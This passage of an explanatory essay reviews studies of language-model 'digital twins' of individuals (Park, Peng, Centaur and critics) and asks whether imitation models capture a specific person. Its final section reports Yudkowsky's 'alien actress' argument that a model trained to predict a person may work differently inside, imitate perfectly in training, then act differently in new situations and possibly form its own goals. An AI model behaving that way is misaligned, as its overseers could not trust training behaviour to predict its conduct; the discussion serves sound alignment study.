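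Park and colleagues checked for some of the same faults in their 2026 revision. When Opus 5.5 was given only a person's demographic details, its answers matched those of a simulation given no information about the person 75 per cent of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61 per cent of the time. Adding interviews and survey answers changed these figures to 64 and 73 per cent, so the extra material made the simulation more like the individual. The two studies used different language models and different questions. Park's simulations had access to a person's answers to other parts of the same survey, while Peng's twins were tested on experiments unlike many of those on record. Peng's group found little improvement with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that the choice of questions explains at least part of the difference between the studies' results.

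### Right about the group, wrong about Marta

A model can predict a group's totals perfectly even if it has no information about which member chose what. Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose porridge and 40 choose toast, and a model predicts those totals. Shuffling its predictions among the 100 people would leave the totals right, but on average only 52 of the individual predictions would be correct.

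*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when it compared Toubia's twins with their human counterparts in 12 experiments. One experiment described the same options to some people as gains and to others as losses. The wording changed people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the group effect fairly well. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins got the direction of the group effect wrong.

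Some of this shortfall may come from people's own inconsistency. These twins also used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. Still, correlations this close to zero mean that the twins predicted almost none of the differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where most models' predictions stayed close to what they would predict for people in general.

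### Centaur and its critics

Centaur predicts people's choices instead of their opinions. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They held back a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict each of their choices from their earlier ones. It typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments left out of its training, including one on logical reasoning, a subject its training data did not cover.

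Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person over a long period. Suppose Marta eats porridge for 50 mornings and then switches to toast for 50. A model that always predicts yesterday's breakfast gets 98 of the last 99 mornings right. But if it saw only the first morning and continued from its own predictions, it would predict porridge every day and miss the switch to toast.

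*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of gap in Centaur. In one task, the option that usually paid out became the worse one halfway through, and some runs of Centaur never switched. The paper compared these runs with a simple learning model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with people. It did use human data for another task, which Centaur had seen in training. People explored more when they had more choices left, and Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and found that it earned about as much as people did and explored to a similar degree. The two groups measured different features of Centaur's behaviour, so a model can pass one test of this kind and fail another.

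The gap matters for anyone who wants an imitation of Marta to reflect for years, because each of its thoughts would depend on its earlier ones. Centaur is also mainly a model of people in general, and it adapts to an individual using the choices she has already made in an experiment. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than the GPT versions, though this may be because Centaur is based on an older Llama model.

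### Two models and a promise

Suppose the record of Marta's life includes 200 occasions when she had to decide whether to keep a promise. Each time, keeping it would have helped the person she had made it to, and she kept about 95 per cent of them. A simple model might give the probability that she keeps a promise as

P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bh)))

Here h is 1 if keeping the promise helps the other person and −1 if it harms them. The number a measures how much she cares about promises as such, and b how much she cares about the other person's welfare. One model has a = 3 and b = 0, and another has a = 0 and b = 3. Both give a probability of 95 per cent on every recorded occasion.

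Then a friend whose illness Marta has promised to keep secret becomes dangerously ill, and his doctors need to know about it. Now h is −1. The first model gives a 95 per cent chance that she stays silent, the second gives 5 per cent, and a model with a = b = 1.5 gives 50 per cent. All three fit the record equally well, and another thousand promises of the usual kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

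A language model would probably base its answer on what it has learned about other people. If most people would tell the doctors, it would predict that Marta would too. This is a sensible guess, but it fails when Marta differs from most people, which is when a machine most needs a model of her in particular. The machine can ask her about the dilemma if she is alive, but not if only her record survives.

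A faithful emulation would reach its answer by the same process as Marta, but an imitation model might not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects on these grounds that Centaur's scores don't show that it works like a mind. Binz and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that training on behaviour alone made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of human brain scans. Learning to predict people may therefore lead a model to process information somewhat as they do, but this is far from showing that it would resolve a new dilemma as a person would.

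Researchers can test some of this by building a model from a person's earlier record and testing it on what the person says or does later. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) describes models built from Dutch panel members' survey answers from before 2023 and tested on the same people's later answers. None of the studies described here compared a model's answer with what a person concluded after months of thought.

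### Predicting someone without simulating her

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* discusses an argument from Yudkowsky that a model trained hard to predict a person such as Marta may become something other than a simulation of her, because predicting a person can be harder than being that person.

If Marta writes an email, even a perfect simulation of her would almost never produce exactly the same words, so trainers learn little from comparing one simulated email with the real one. They instead score a model by the probability it gave to what she wrote. One run of a simulation can produce a sample of her behaviour, but estimating a probability takes many runs. If a reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance, estimating that chance to within about 10 per cent takes around 100,000 runs. Estimating the chance of each next word in her email is harder still, because the trainers would have to discard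 every run in which the email began differently.

Training may therefore favour a model that calculates these probabilities by a quicker method. Such a model could be more capable than Marta and work differently inside. Yudkowsky compares it to an alien actress who can play a human being without resembling one. The model might imitate Marta perfectly in every situation its training covered, then behave differently in a new one. The post's author accepts the argument but thinks it is unclear whether such a model would develop long-term goals of its own.

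The author observes that the difficulty disappears if behaviour is fully predictable. If Marta could write only one email in a given situation, a single run of the simulation would produce it and show that its probability was 1. The author therefore proposes that the trainers give the model detailed recordings of her brain, which would make her next action much easier to predict.

This creates a new problem, because a recording made just before she reaches for the porridge may already contain her decision. The model could learn to read the decision without learning how she makes it. The author therefore proposes using older and older recordings as training goes on. The model might first be given a recording from a tenth of a second before she acts, then one from a minute before, then one from an hour before. To keep predicting correctly, it would have to work out what her brain did in between.

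But chance matters again as the recordings get older. An hour-old recording can't show that a phone call from a friend has since changed her mind. The author calls this the biggest obstacle, and says the training data would have to include everything from the outside world that affects her, which would require a very carefully constructed environment. Even then, noise in her own brain could make her later choices uncertain, and the alien actress might again have an advantage over a simulation.

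The author also wants to train the model from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much more capable than the person. Park, Toubia, Binz and their colleagues started with large language models, so their results don't test this proposal. The post reports no experiment either. One reader suggested letting an AI learn about the whole world, including Marta, and then extracting its model of her. That model could keep up with her as she changed, but someone would first have to find which part of the AI's knowledge represented her.
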